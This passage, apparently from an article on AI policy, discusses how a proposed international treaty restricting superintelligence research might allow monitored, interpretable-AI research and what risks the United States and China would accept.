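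This strictness makes sense because people could misuse even a perfectly interpretable superintelligence. But one condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have reliable ways to make superintelligence safe, and a new design might be one of those ways. The treaty leaves some room to develop one. Its technical body could classify a line of research as "controlled" instead of banned, which would let it continue under monitoring. It could also exempt activities that its director considered safe from the limits on training.

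Such an exception might let researchers build interpretable systems that are no more capable than existing opaque models. They could then find out whether an interpretable design can do the same work. The United States and China would each have to accept the risk that the other would secretly use what it learned to build more capable systems.
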